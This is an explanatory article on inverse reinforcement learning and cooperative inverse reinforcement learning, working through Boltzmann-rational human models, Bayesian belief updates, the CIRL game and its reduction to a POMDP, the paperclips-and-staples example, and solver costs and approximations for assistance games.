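# Learning what a person wants from their actions: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in practice

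## What does it mean to learn what someone wants from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a person's goals from their behaviour. It matters in designing machines because people can seldom write down everything they want a machine to do, but much of what they leave out shows in how they act. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) extends the idea to a person and a machine working together towards a goal that only the person knows.

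A commuter types her office address into a navigation app. The address leaves out that she dislikes the steep hill on the shortest route and would gladly drive longer to avoid it, and she might not think to mention either if someone asked. Her driving shows both, because most mornings she ignores the suggested turn and takes the flat road along the river. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes a much larger example, in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

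The commuter is the operator, the human whose goal the system is meant to serve, and the app is the assistant. Researchers often call them "the human" and "the robot", even when the robot is only software.

### From behaviour back to rewards

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the commuter's car is, what time it is, and how heavy the traffic is. An action is something she can do in that state, such as turning left. Her policy is the rule that determines which action she takes in each state, or how likely she is to take each one, whether or not she could put the rule into words. A reward function scores what happens. The standard assumption is that she tries to maximize the sum of these scores over time, usually with later scores counting for somewhat less. The value of an action therefore includes its consequences. For example, turning onto the river road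 may add a minute now but avoid a climb later.

Most reward functions in this literature have a fixed form with some unknown numbers, called the reward parameters and usually written θ. A driver's reward might be a weighted sum of minutes on the road, metres climbed and dangerous junctions crossed, with θ as the list of weights. Learning what a particular driver wants means learning her θ.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which sets the scores, and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This works for chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It works much less well for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows quite what scores to write. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998): observe how an agent behaves in varied circumstances, and determine the reward function it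 is optimising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for doing this. Two need the agent's complete policy. The third works from a finite set of observed paths, which is all an assistant has in practice. Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, which remains a difficulty for the field.

Inferring what an operator wants can have advantages over copying what they do. Ng and Russell preferred to infer rewards partly because a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. A reward function can also remain useful when circumstances change. If the river road closes, a copied habit of turning left is useless, but an app that has the commuter's weights can look for another flat route. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot. After the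 experimenters disabled two of its legs, a version that had learned by imitation failed completely, while another version learned to crawl using a reward function inferred through IRL.

Economists have also inferred preferences from choices since the 1970s, using methods called discrete choice, to predict what people would do under new conditions. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records hold little direct evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust also describe, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how the market would respond to other rates.

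### Instructions, ratings and actions

An instruction takes little effort to give and can cover situations that have never come up, but it leaves out whatever the speaker takes for granted. In *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) imagines a domestic robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the owner's cat. Russell's position in the profile is that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". On this view, the request for dinner should shift the assistant's belief about θ, its probability distribution over the possible values, without making the assistant certain.

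When people rate something, they answer a question that somebody else chose. Developers of language models rely on ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human ratings scores highly. Raters are usually asked which of two outputs is better. An advantage of this question is that people can answer it about work they could not have produced themselves, but their answer covers only that pair. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to communicate compared with how people ordinarily make themselves understood.

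The commuter's turn onto the river road is a different kind of evidence, because she makes it to get to work and would make it even with the app switched off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write that people "leak" information about what they want. A household robot that finds shoes in a neat row by the front door can infer that someone cares about the arrangement, because someone must have lined them up. Metz and colleagues report a similar, common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, which a machine has to extract from things like facial expressions or remarks not addressed to anyone.

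Demonstrations are both ordinary actions and deliberate feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats them as one type of feedback alongside ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions. A cook who shows a robot how to make soup goes through roughly the same motions as a cook making soup to eat. But the first cook is trying to teach, and so may slow down, exaggerate, or open a drawer just to show what is in it.

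Some evidence suggests that people misjudge their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary email tasks and asked which one they would rather have an AI system draft. In 750 comparisons, the effort of writing the email predicted the choices (a rank correlation of 0.60 across the 16 tasks), and urgency did not predict them at all. Yet participants ranked urgency first among the possible reasons. A rule that weighted the factors by these stated rankings matched 57.7% of the choices, while one with weights based on behaviour matched 61.3%.

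That gap is modest. Participants ranked effort only just behind urgency (an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06), and a rule that weighted every factor equally reached 58.9%. The choices were also answers to a researcher's question about imaginary emails, so they belong with ratings rather than with things people do for their own purposes. The experiment is a reason to distrust people's explanations of their preferences, but it doesn't measure how much better an assistant would do by watching them deal with their own mail.

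### How much one choice should count

Jeon and colleagues showed that a single calculation can handle all of this evidence if the assistant treats each piece as a choice from a set of options. An operator who gives an instruction chooses one sentence from the many she could have said. A rater chooses between two outputs. The commuter chooses among routes, but the assistant has to guess what her options were. If she does not know that the main road has reopened, her turn onto the river road is no evidence that she prefers it to the main road.

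The assistant also needs a human model, an assumption about how the operator's actions depend on θ. The simplest one is that she always takes the best available action. Real people do not, and under that assumption a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore uses a softer rule:

P(action | θ) = exp(β × value of that action under θ) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value under θ) over all available actions

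A person who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. She is more likely to choose better actions, but no action is certain. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, her probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Only differences in value matter, so adding ten points to every action's value doesn't change how likely she is to choose each one.

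Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit and interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' interpretation, the person always chooses the best option, but her choices look random because the observer can't see some of her reasons. In Bayesian IRL, which introduced the formula to the field, the randomness represents error. The arithmetic of a single choice is the same under both interpretations, but they explain an odd choice differently. If the commuter takes the hill one morning, she may have made a mistake, or she may be giving a colleague a lift.

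Suppose she comes to a fork and turns left. Before she turns, the assistant gives two possible goals a probability of 0.50 each. Under goal A, she cares about the river road, so turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth 0. Under goal B, she only wants to arrive, so either turn is worth 1.

With β = 1, an operator with goal A turns left with probability e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), which is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.88. An operator with goal B turns left half the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed left turn under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. The assistant's belief in A therefore rises from 0.50 to (0.50 × 0.88) ÷ (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.50), or about 0.64.

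With β = 5, an operator with goal A almost always turns left, but seeing one left turn raises the belief in goal A only to about 0.67. An operator with goal B still turns left half the time, so no value of β can take the belief above two thirds after one left turn. A right turn would be strong evidence for goal B, because an operator with goal A almost never turns right.

| Assumed β | Chance of left under A | Chance of left under B | Belief in A after a left turn | Belief in A after a right turn |
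|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.0001 |

These differences build up over repeated observations. Suppose the commuter turns left on four mornings of a working week and right on one, and the assistant treats the mornings as independent. Its belief in goal A ends the week at about 0.70 with β = 1 and at roughly 0.0015 with β = 5. The driving and the two candidate goals are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the human model. If A was the true goal and the commuter turned right only to give the colleague a lift, the assistant with β = 5 has nearly ruled it out because of one errand.

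Setting β very low is also unsafe, because an assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found the same trade-off in simulation. A demonstrator moved through a grid along a path chosen to be informative, and a robot inferred her reward function from that path under different assumptions about how rational she was. The robot lost the least reward at intermediate values of β. At very high values, many reward functions predicted the same perfect path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which one was hers.

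Models of this kind can predict real behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues applied one to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. The inferred θ can still be wrong when the predictions are good, because many reward functions can fit the same choices.

### The trouble with coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to what a machine would do with the result of plain IRL, and to what plain IRL assumes about the person it observes. They did not object to Bayesian updating.

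An assistant that watches someone each morning will soon infer that coffee ranks high in her reward function. If it then adopts that function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. The designer can easily prevent this by giving the assistant one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward. Whatever the assistant learns about coffee then makes it better at bringing her a cup.

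The other, more fundamental objection is that standard IRL assumes the operator pursues her goal efficiently, as though nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly and in silence never opens the cupboard with the spare supplies or leaves the pot too long on the heating plate, so a robot watching her learns nothing about either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that she would do better to explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and warn about the hot plate. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol and try making a cup under her guidance, even if its first attempts are bad.

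Plain IRL cannot represent any of this. Under its assumptions, an operator who opens a cupboard only to show its contents has either made a mistake or enjoys opening cupboards. A finite β does not help much, because it allows for deviations from the efficient path but does not treat them as deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed to model the operator and the assistant as two players in one cooperative game, which gives her a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to ask.

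## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning set up the problem?

The game builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in AI for making decisions over time. An MDP has one decision-maker, who sees the current state, chooses an action and collects a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a second decision-maker and let only one of them see the parameters of the reward. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of a broader class called assistance games, though later papers often use the two names interchangeably.

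### The parts of the game

A CIRL game has eight parts. The right-hand column applies them to the commuter and her navigation app.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the car is, the time, the traffic |
| A_H | The operator's actions | Turning left or right, driving straight on |
| A_R | The assistant's actions | Suggesting a route, asking a question, staying silent |
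| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How far the car gets and how the traffic changes |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | The possible weights on minutes, metres climbed and dangerous junctions |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward for one step | How good that stretch of the trip was for her |
| P₀ | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ | What drivers in general tend to want |
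| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later minute counts than one now |

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a value of θ from P₀. Only the operator sees θ, but she and the assistant both know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The next state then follows from T. In the original definition, the players act at the same time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the operator move first so that the assistant can respond to her action within the same step.

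The reward counts towards the assistant's score, but the assistant does not observe it. Its policy may depend on past states and actions, but not on past rewards. If it could see the reward after each step, it could often work out θ from the rewards without paying much attention to the operator.

Solving for optimal play means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total:

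J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the expectation is over all random quantities, including θ. The best pair therefore does best on average over all the operators the assistant might have met. It can serve an operator with unusual tastes poorly if that helps it serve those with common tastes well.

### An earlier model with a fixed person

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had set out much of this two years earlier. It defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant watches a person pursue a goal it cannot see and takes turns with them to help. There too, the person and the assistant have the same objective. In one test case, a computer user clicks through folders to find a file, while the assistant guesses the destination and offers shortcuts.

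The difference is that a hidden-goal MDP takes the person's policy as fixed, with a set probability of each action for each state and goal. That policy need not be a good one, and a developer can estimate it from records of what users do. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and the person is part of the environment. In the worst case, the problem is still among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a certain outcome.

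But a fixed policy of this kind depends only on the state and the goal, so the user clicks in the same way whether the assistant has no idea where the file is or has already guessed. She cannot notice that opening a particular folder early would bring up the right shortcut. CIRL optimises her policy together with the assistant's, and her policy can respond to what the assistant believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this crucial for modelling her incentive to teach. It also makes the model more demanding, since a developer can measure what users do but cannot make them follow an optimal policy.

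### Why the players teach and learn

An operator in CIRL can benefit from teaching the assistant even when the reward function has no term for information. Her action changes both the world and the assistant's belief about what she wants. The assistant's later actions depend on that belief, and she also receives the reward from those actions. She therefore has a reason to accept a little less reward now if the assistant will help her more later.

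The assistant has the same reason to ask questions. Suppose it is choosing between two routes, one worth 10 to the commuter and the other worth 4. If it thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, guessing earns 7 on average. If she always answers correctly and her annoyance at being asked subtracts 1, asking earns 9, so the assistant should ask. Once it is 90% sure which route is better, guessing earns 9.4 on average, so it should guess. Asking and guessing are equally good when it is 5/6 sure, and this threshold follows from the values above, so no programmer has to set it.

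This separates CIRL from research on optimal teaching, which treats learning as the objective and looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. Learning is a by-product of a CIRL game, and the operator stops teaching when the assistant knows enough, or when every remaining candidate for θ calls for the same help. Economists study the related principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with desires of their own. The CIRL assistant has no competing desires, so the difficulty comes entirely from its uncertainty about θ.

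The change also affects which kinds of evidence the theory can account for. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that under plain IRL a person can't describe a goal in words and can only show the system how they would like it to talk. Describing a goal makes sense as an action only if the speaker expects it to change what the listener does.

### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies looks hard. A problem in which several actors share a goal but see different things is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), and general algorithms for solving it take doubly exponential time. Each actor may have to reason about what the others have seen and what they think it has seen.

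The only hidden information in a CIRL game is θ, which the operator learns before the first move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. They took the method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the players can see. In a CIRL game, the coordinator therefore sees everything except θ.

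At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the operator a rule that lists what to do for every possible θ. The operator looks up her own θ and acts accordingly. If the rule is "turn left under goal A and right under goal B", the coordinator can infer her goal from her turn, but it learns nothing if the rule is "turn left under either goal". Choosing good rules therefore includes deciding when her actions should be informative.

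The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem over time in which part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, and that this POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. With 1,000 possible traffic situations and 20 possible sets of weights, that is 20,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each actor's history of observations, which grows at every step. Nobody has to build the coordinator, because both players have all the information it uses and can work out its instructions themselves.

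An optimal policy in any POMDP needs only the current belief about the hidden state, because past actions and observations matter only for what they imply about that state. The coordinator and the assistant have the same belief about θ, so this result also applies to the game. There is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the operator's action depends only on those and θ. Statisticians call the belief a sufficient statistic. If two different months of driving both leave the app with a belief of 0.70 in goal A, it can discard the details of either month and make the same suggestion.

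The assistant updates that belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(her action | state, old belief, θ)

In an ordinary POMDP, the last factor is a fact about the world, like the error rate of a sensor. In CIRL it comes from the operator's policy, which is part of the solution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise that the update depends on her entire policy as well as on the action she took. A left turn has no fixed meaning, so to interpret it the assistant has to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

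The reduction makes the set of hidden states manageable, but the number of choices the coordinator has at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. If each player has four actions and θ has two possible values, the coordinator must consider 4 × 4², or 64, combinations of an assistant's action and an operator's rule. With ten possible values of θ, it must consider more than four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster method that avoids this growth.

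### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to prove that an operator can do better than acting as though nobody were watching. The example is an apprenticeship game, which has a learning phase and then a deployment phase in which the assistant works alone. In this example, each phase is a single action.

The operator wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees what she makes and can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. It starts with a uniform prior, treating all values of θ as equally likely.

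The assistant will get no further evidence, so it does best by acting as if θ equaled m, the mean of its belief. Under that assumption, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. It should make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

A literal operator, who simply pursues her goal, makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. At 0.5 all three options are worth 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. An assistant that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

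Suppose the operator's θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. These are her options against that assistant:

| She makes | Worth to her now | The assistant then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The literal demonstration earns her the most immediate reward but lowers her total by more than four points. Russell (2019), in the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, puts the same figures in dollars. By giving up two cents on her own turn, she raises the total from $46.92 to $51.00.

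How far from 0.5 should she go on making one of each? If she makes two staples, she ends up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, she ends up with 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ), which is 51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips, 92θ = 51, gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response, the policy that earns her the most given the assistant's fixed policy, is to make one of each whenever θ is between these two values.

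She is no longer behaving as the assistant assumed, so it has to reconsider its replies. If she makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the best reply. If she makes one of each, θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, and the best reply is still 50 of each. By symmetry, the assistant's reply to two paperclips doesn't change either. Neither player can now gain by changing only their own policy.

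She teaches the assistant only when the gain from its work exceeds what she loses on her own. If θ is 0.445, she would rather have the assistant make 50 of each (worth 50) than 90 staples (worth 49.95). But to get that gain of 0.05, she would have to make one of each herself, which is worth 0.11 less than two staples, so she makes the staples.

One step in the example looks fragile. Under a uniform prior, θ has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, so an assistant that expects perfectly literal behaviour never expects to see one of each, and its reply to that depends on the convention for breaking ties. The replies stay the same under a more realistic human model, though. If the assistant models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, its belief about θ has a mean of exactly 0.5 after one of each, by symmetry, and about 0.36 after two staples.

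The example shows that plain IRL can be the assistant's best response to a literal operator even though literal behaviour is not her best response to IRL. The average loss here is small, though. Under the uniform prior, the literal pair earns 69 on average and the improved pair about 69.27. The operator changes her behaviour for only the middle 11% or so of the possible values of θ.

### A simulated demonstration

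The gains were much larger in the grid-world simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the assistant lost the least reward at intermediate values of β. For the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered a robot around the grid while the assistant watched. The assistant then took over from a random square. Each square's reward depended on how close it was to certain points on the map, and θ held a weight between −1 and 1 for each point. Both players knew where the points were, but only the demonstrator knew the weights.

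The assistant used maximum-entropy IRL, a method that looks for weights under which people would, on average, pass as close to each point as the demonstrator did. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the assistant learned where that square was and little else. An instructive demonstrator used what it knew about the assistant's method. It first worked out how much time near each point the assistant would expect from someone with the true weights. Then it chose a path that came close to this pattern while still earning a good reward:

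score of a path = reward along the path − η × (distance from the expected pattern)²

η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching compared with earning reward during the demonstration. On one map with two high-reward areas, the instructive path visited both, and the assistant's estimate of the rewards was much closer to the truth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each, once with 3 features (the points on the map) and once with 10. They measured regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. With 3 features, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. Instructive demonstrations also did better on two other measures of the assistant's error.

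All of this gain came from how the demonstrator acted, because the assistant still interpreted every path as ordinary expert behaviour. But the demonstrator was a program that knew exactly how the assistant learned, so the results show how much good teaching could help, not how much of it a real person would provide.

### What practice has to relax

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real problem involves several people, rewards that change and a great deal of partial information. Even with one person and one assistant, CIRL makes four assumptions that practical systems have to relax:

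- the operator knows θ;
- both players start from the same prior;
- θ stays fixed;
- the two can coordinate their policies in advance.

People often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an operator who repeatedly picks from a set of options without knowing how good each one is. The assistant sees her pick and can replace it with another option, but only she sees how good the result was. If she already knew the best option and only occasionally failed to pick it, the assistant could choose whatever she had picked most often and would make only a limited number of mistakes.

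If the person is still learning what she likes, the same rule can fail permanently. Her first cup from the better of two cafés might happen to be bad, so she switches to the other. The assistant takes this as her preference and starts ordering from there, and neither of them tries the better café again. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair has a positive probability of getting stuck on the worse option. They also found a remedy for cases where the person most often picks the option with the best average so far. The assistant follows her most frequent pick but occasionally tries each of the others, less and less often over time. The share of bad choices then shrinks towards zero.

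The shared prior matters because the operator must know what the assistant believes to tell which action would inform it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version of the game, either player can calculate the assistant's belief at any time, but a real commuter has never seen her app's prior. Suppose she assumes the app starts with a belief of 0.50 in goal A, when it actually starts at 0.05 because most drivers only want to arrive. With β = 1, she would expect one left turn to raise the belief to 0.64. It rises only to about 0.08, so she may stop teaching long before the app has learned her goal.

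If θ is fixed, the assistant can treat all its evidence as evidence about the same preferences. But if the commuter starts taking a carsick child to school, years of inference about her old preferences will mislead it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow θ to take a new value in every round, as long as the sequence of values does not depend on how the players act. Their assistant also sees the reward after each round, an advantage it lacks in the original game. They built learning algorithms for both players that, over many rounds, earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

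Advance coordination is the hardest of the four to do without. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the operator saw θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players this way is infeasible in reality. Without an agreement, the players may settle on different codes. The office-supplies game has a second stable pair of policies in which the signals are reversed, so the operator makes two paperclips to get 90 staples and two staples to get 90 paperclips. This earns only about one point less on average than the natural code. But if an operator with θ = 0.2 uses the natural code and the assistant uses the reversed one, she makes two staples, gets 90 paperclips, and ends up with 19.6 points instead of 73.6.

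In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' approach, the assistant learns its part from the rewards instead of relying on a prior agreement. The operator's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to learn. If the two share a code from the start, they learn faster, and their shortfall against the 63% benchmark grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, instead of with T to the power 3/4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 100 instead of 1,000. With or without a shared code, the guarantee holds only if the operator also follows her algorithm. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell noted that designers have no such control over people, whose behaviour depends on their biology, training and upbringing.

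## Can the game be solved in reasonable time?

Even if designers could program the operator, finding the best pair of policies would still take too long in all but small games. The main obstacle is that the number of rules the coordinator can give the operator grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ.

### Where the time goes

Malik and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to solve the game in a simulated kitchen. The operator wants one of several recipes, and the assistant doesn't know which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. They earn 1 if they make the right recipe and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, each player has three options, so the coordinator has 3 × 3ⁿ possible actions when there are n recipes, or 27 for two recipes and 2,187 for six.

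An exact solver has even more to consider, because it compares whole plans. A plan consists of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the operator might do. With three recipes there are 81 actions and three possible observations, which makes 81 × 81³, or about 43 million, two-step plans. A fourth recipe raises the number to about 3.5 billion. The solver can discard most of them as never worth following, but it has to generate them first.

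### Computing the operator's move

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor by using the fact that nothing is hidden from the operator. Their solver works backwards from the last step, so when it considers a plan for the assistant, it already knows the value of every follow-up. One plan might be to make bread now, then tomatoes if the operator makes tomatoes and more bread if she makes bread. An operator who wants soup can work out where each of her own actions would lead under this plan, and so can the solver:

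value of her action = Σ P(next state) × value of the follow-up plan in that state

The solver computes this for every recipe and every action she could take, then picks her best action for each recipe. With six recipes and three actions, it computes 18 values instead of searching through 729 rules. It then only has to search over the assistant's actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policies are still optimal, and that each step needs less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|, the number of possible rules.

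These are the times for the two-ingredient kitchen:

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard solver | Modified solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified solver was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both solvers more than adding recipes did. With a third ingredient, the standard solver had not finished after two hours, while the modified solver took five seconds.

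The same change improved approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration saves time by computing values only for a sample of possible beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the highest possible value with five, six and seven ingredients. Another method samples futures at random. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the change raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.63.

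The method also allows for operators who make mistakes. In the coordinator's version, the operator always carries out her instruction exactly. The modified solver computes the value of each of her actions, which the Boltzmann formula needs. Suppose her only options are making tomatoes, which leads to the right soup, worth 1, and making bread, which leads to the wrong one, worth 0. If β = 1, she makes tomatoes 73% of the time, so the solver values the plan at 0.73 instead of 1. Other models of error also work, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value to her, including the value of the assistant's later help. This excludes, for example, a driver who turns left out of habit, whatever the turn is worth to her.

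The remaining problem is still a POMDP, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and three observations, there are 81 two-step plans, about 1.6 million three-step plans and more than 10¹⁹ four-step plans before any pruning. Malik and colleagues solved one game with about ten billion states, but earlier work in this area considered only around ten possible goals or fewer, according to Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) in *AssistanceZero*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider this kind of planning too slow for an assistant that must act while the person waits.

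### Treating the operator as part of the environment

The most common simplification is to fix a model of the human, as in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP, and compute only the assistant's best response. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the simplified problem is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the assistance POMDP.

Fern and colleagues proved that the worst case is still hard. But the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule no longer depend on the assistant's plan, so the developer can fix them in advance and then use any method for single-agent POMDPs, including reinforcement learning with a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach in a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

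A very simple human model can make the problem easy. In Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the operator does nothing until a random moment, when she reveals her entire reward function. Until then, the assistant has no way to learn about it. If she has the same probability p of revealing it at every step, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP, which a computer can solve efficiently. The assistant scores each state as follows:

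score = (1 − p) × average reward in that state + p × average value of starting from that state once θ is known

Turner and colleagues compare this assistant to an Uber driver waiting for a customer. Suppose the next customer has a 50% chance of being at the airport. Waiting at the airport is worth 10 if the customer turns up there and 2 otherwise, while waiting in the city centre is worth 7 either way. The centre is the better place to wait, because waiting at the airport is worth 6 on average.

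Fixing the human model has the same drawback as the hidden-goal MDP, because the operator no longer adapts to the assistant. In the office-supplies game, an operator with θ = 0.49 gains about four points by making one of each item instead of two staples. A solver that takes her literal policy as given can't discover this, because it never considers changing that policy. The developer could model an operator who teaches, but would have to decide in advance how she does it. A real commuter might take a detour to teach her app that she likes the river road, then stop once the app seems to have learned this. If the human model predicts that the detours will continue, the app may infer that she no longer likes the road.

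*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) keeps some of this adaptation. At the start of each episode, the assistant announces its policy, and the person plans her best response to it, perhaps with Boltzmann errors. In one example, the assistant unlocks doors in a maze while the person walks to a target that only she knows. By opening different doors in different episodes and watching which routes she takes, the assistant can narrow down the target without ever seeing a reward. But she plans only for the current episode, so she has no reason to teach the assistant for later ones. She must also know the assistant's whole policy before she starts, which would be difficult for a commuter.

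### Assuming that the next step will settle everything

Another shortcut keeps the uncertainty about θ for the current step only. The assistant chooses its action as though it will know θ perfectly from the next step onwards. In the single-agent case, this approximation is called QMDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend it to two players by assuming that, after the current step, both know θ and act as a single mind. The assistant then scores each of its possible actions:

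score of a_R = Σ b(θ) × Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here b(θ) is the assistant's belief after seeing the operator's action a_H, and Q is the value of the two actions if both players know θ afterwards. Computing Q requires solving one ordinary MDP for each possible θ, so doubling the number of goals roughly doubles the work.

The approximation undervalues learning because it assumes the assistant will get the information it needs without acting to get it. In the earlier choice between two routes, guessing gave an average reward of 7 and asking gave 9. Suppose the assistant can also wait one step, which lowers the reward by 0.5. The approximation gives waiting a value of 9.5, because it assumes the assistant will know by then which route is worth 10, so the assistant waits. As long as the commuter sits at a junction and does nothing informative, the assistant faces the same calculation at every step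 and never asks, even though asking was the best choice from the start.

For the same reason, the approximation undervalues the operator's teaching. It counts how her action improves the assistant's immediate reply, but not how it helps later, because it assumes the assistant will already know what she wants by then. It therefore assigns no value to a demonstration that helps only after several more steps.

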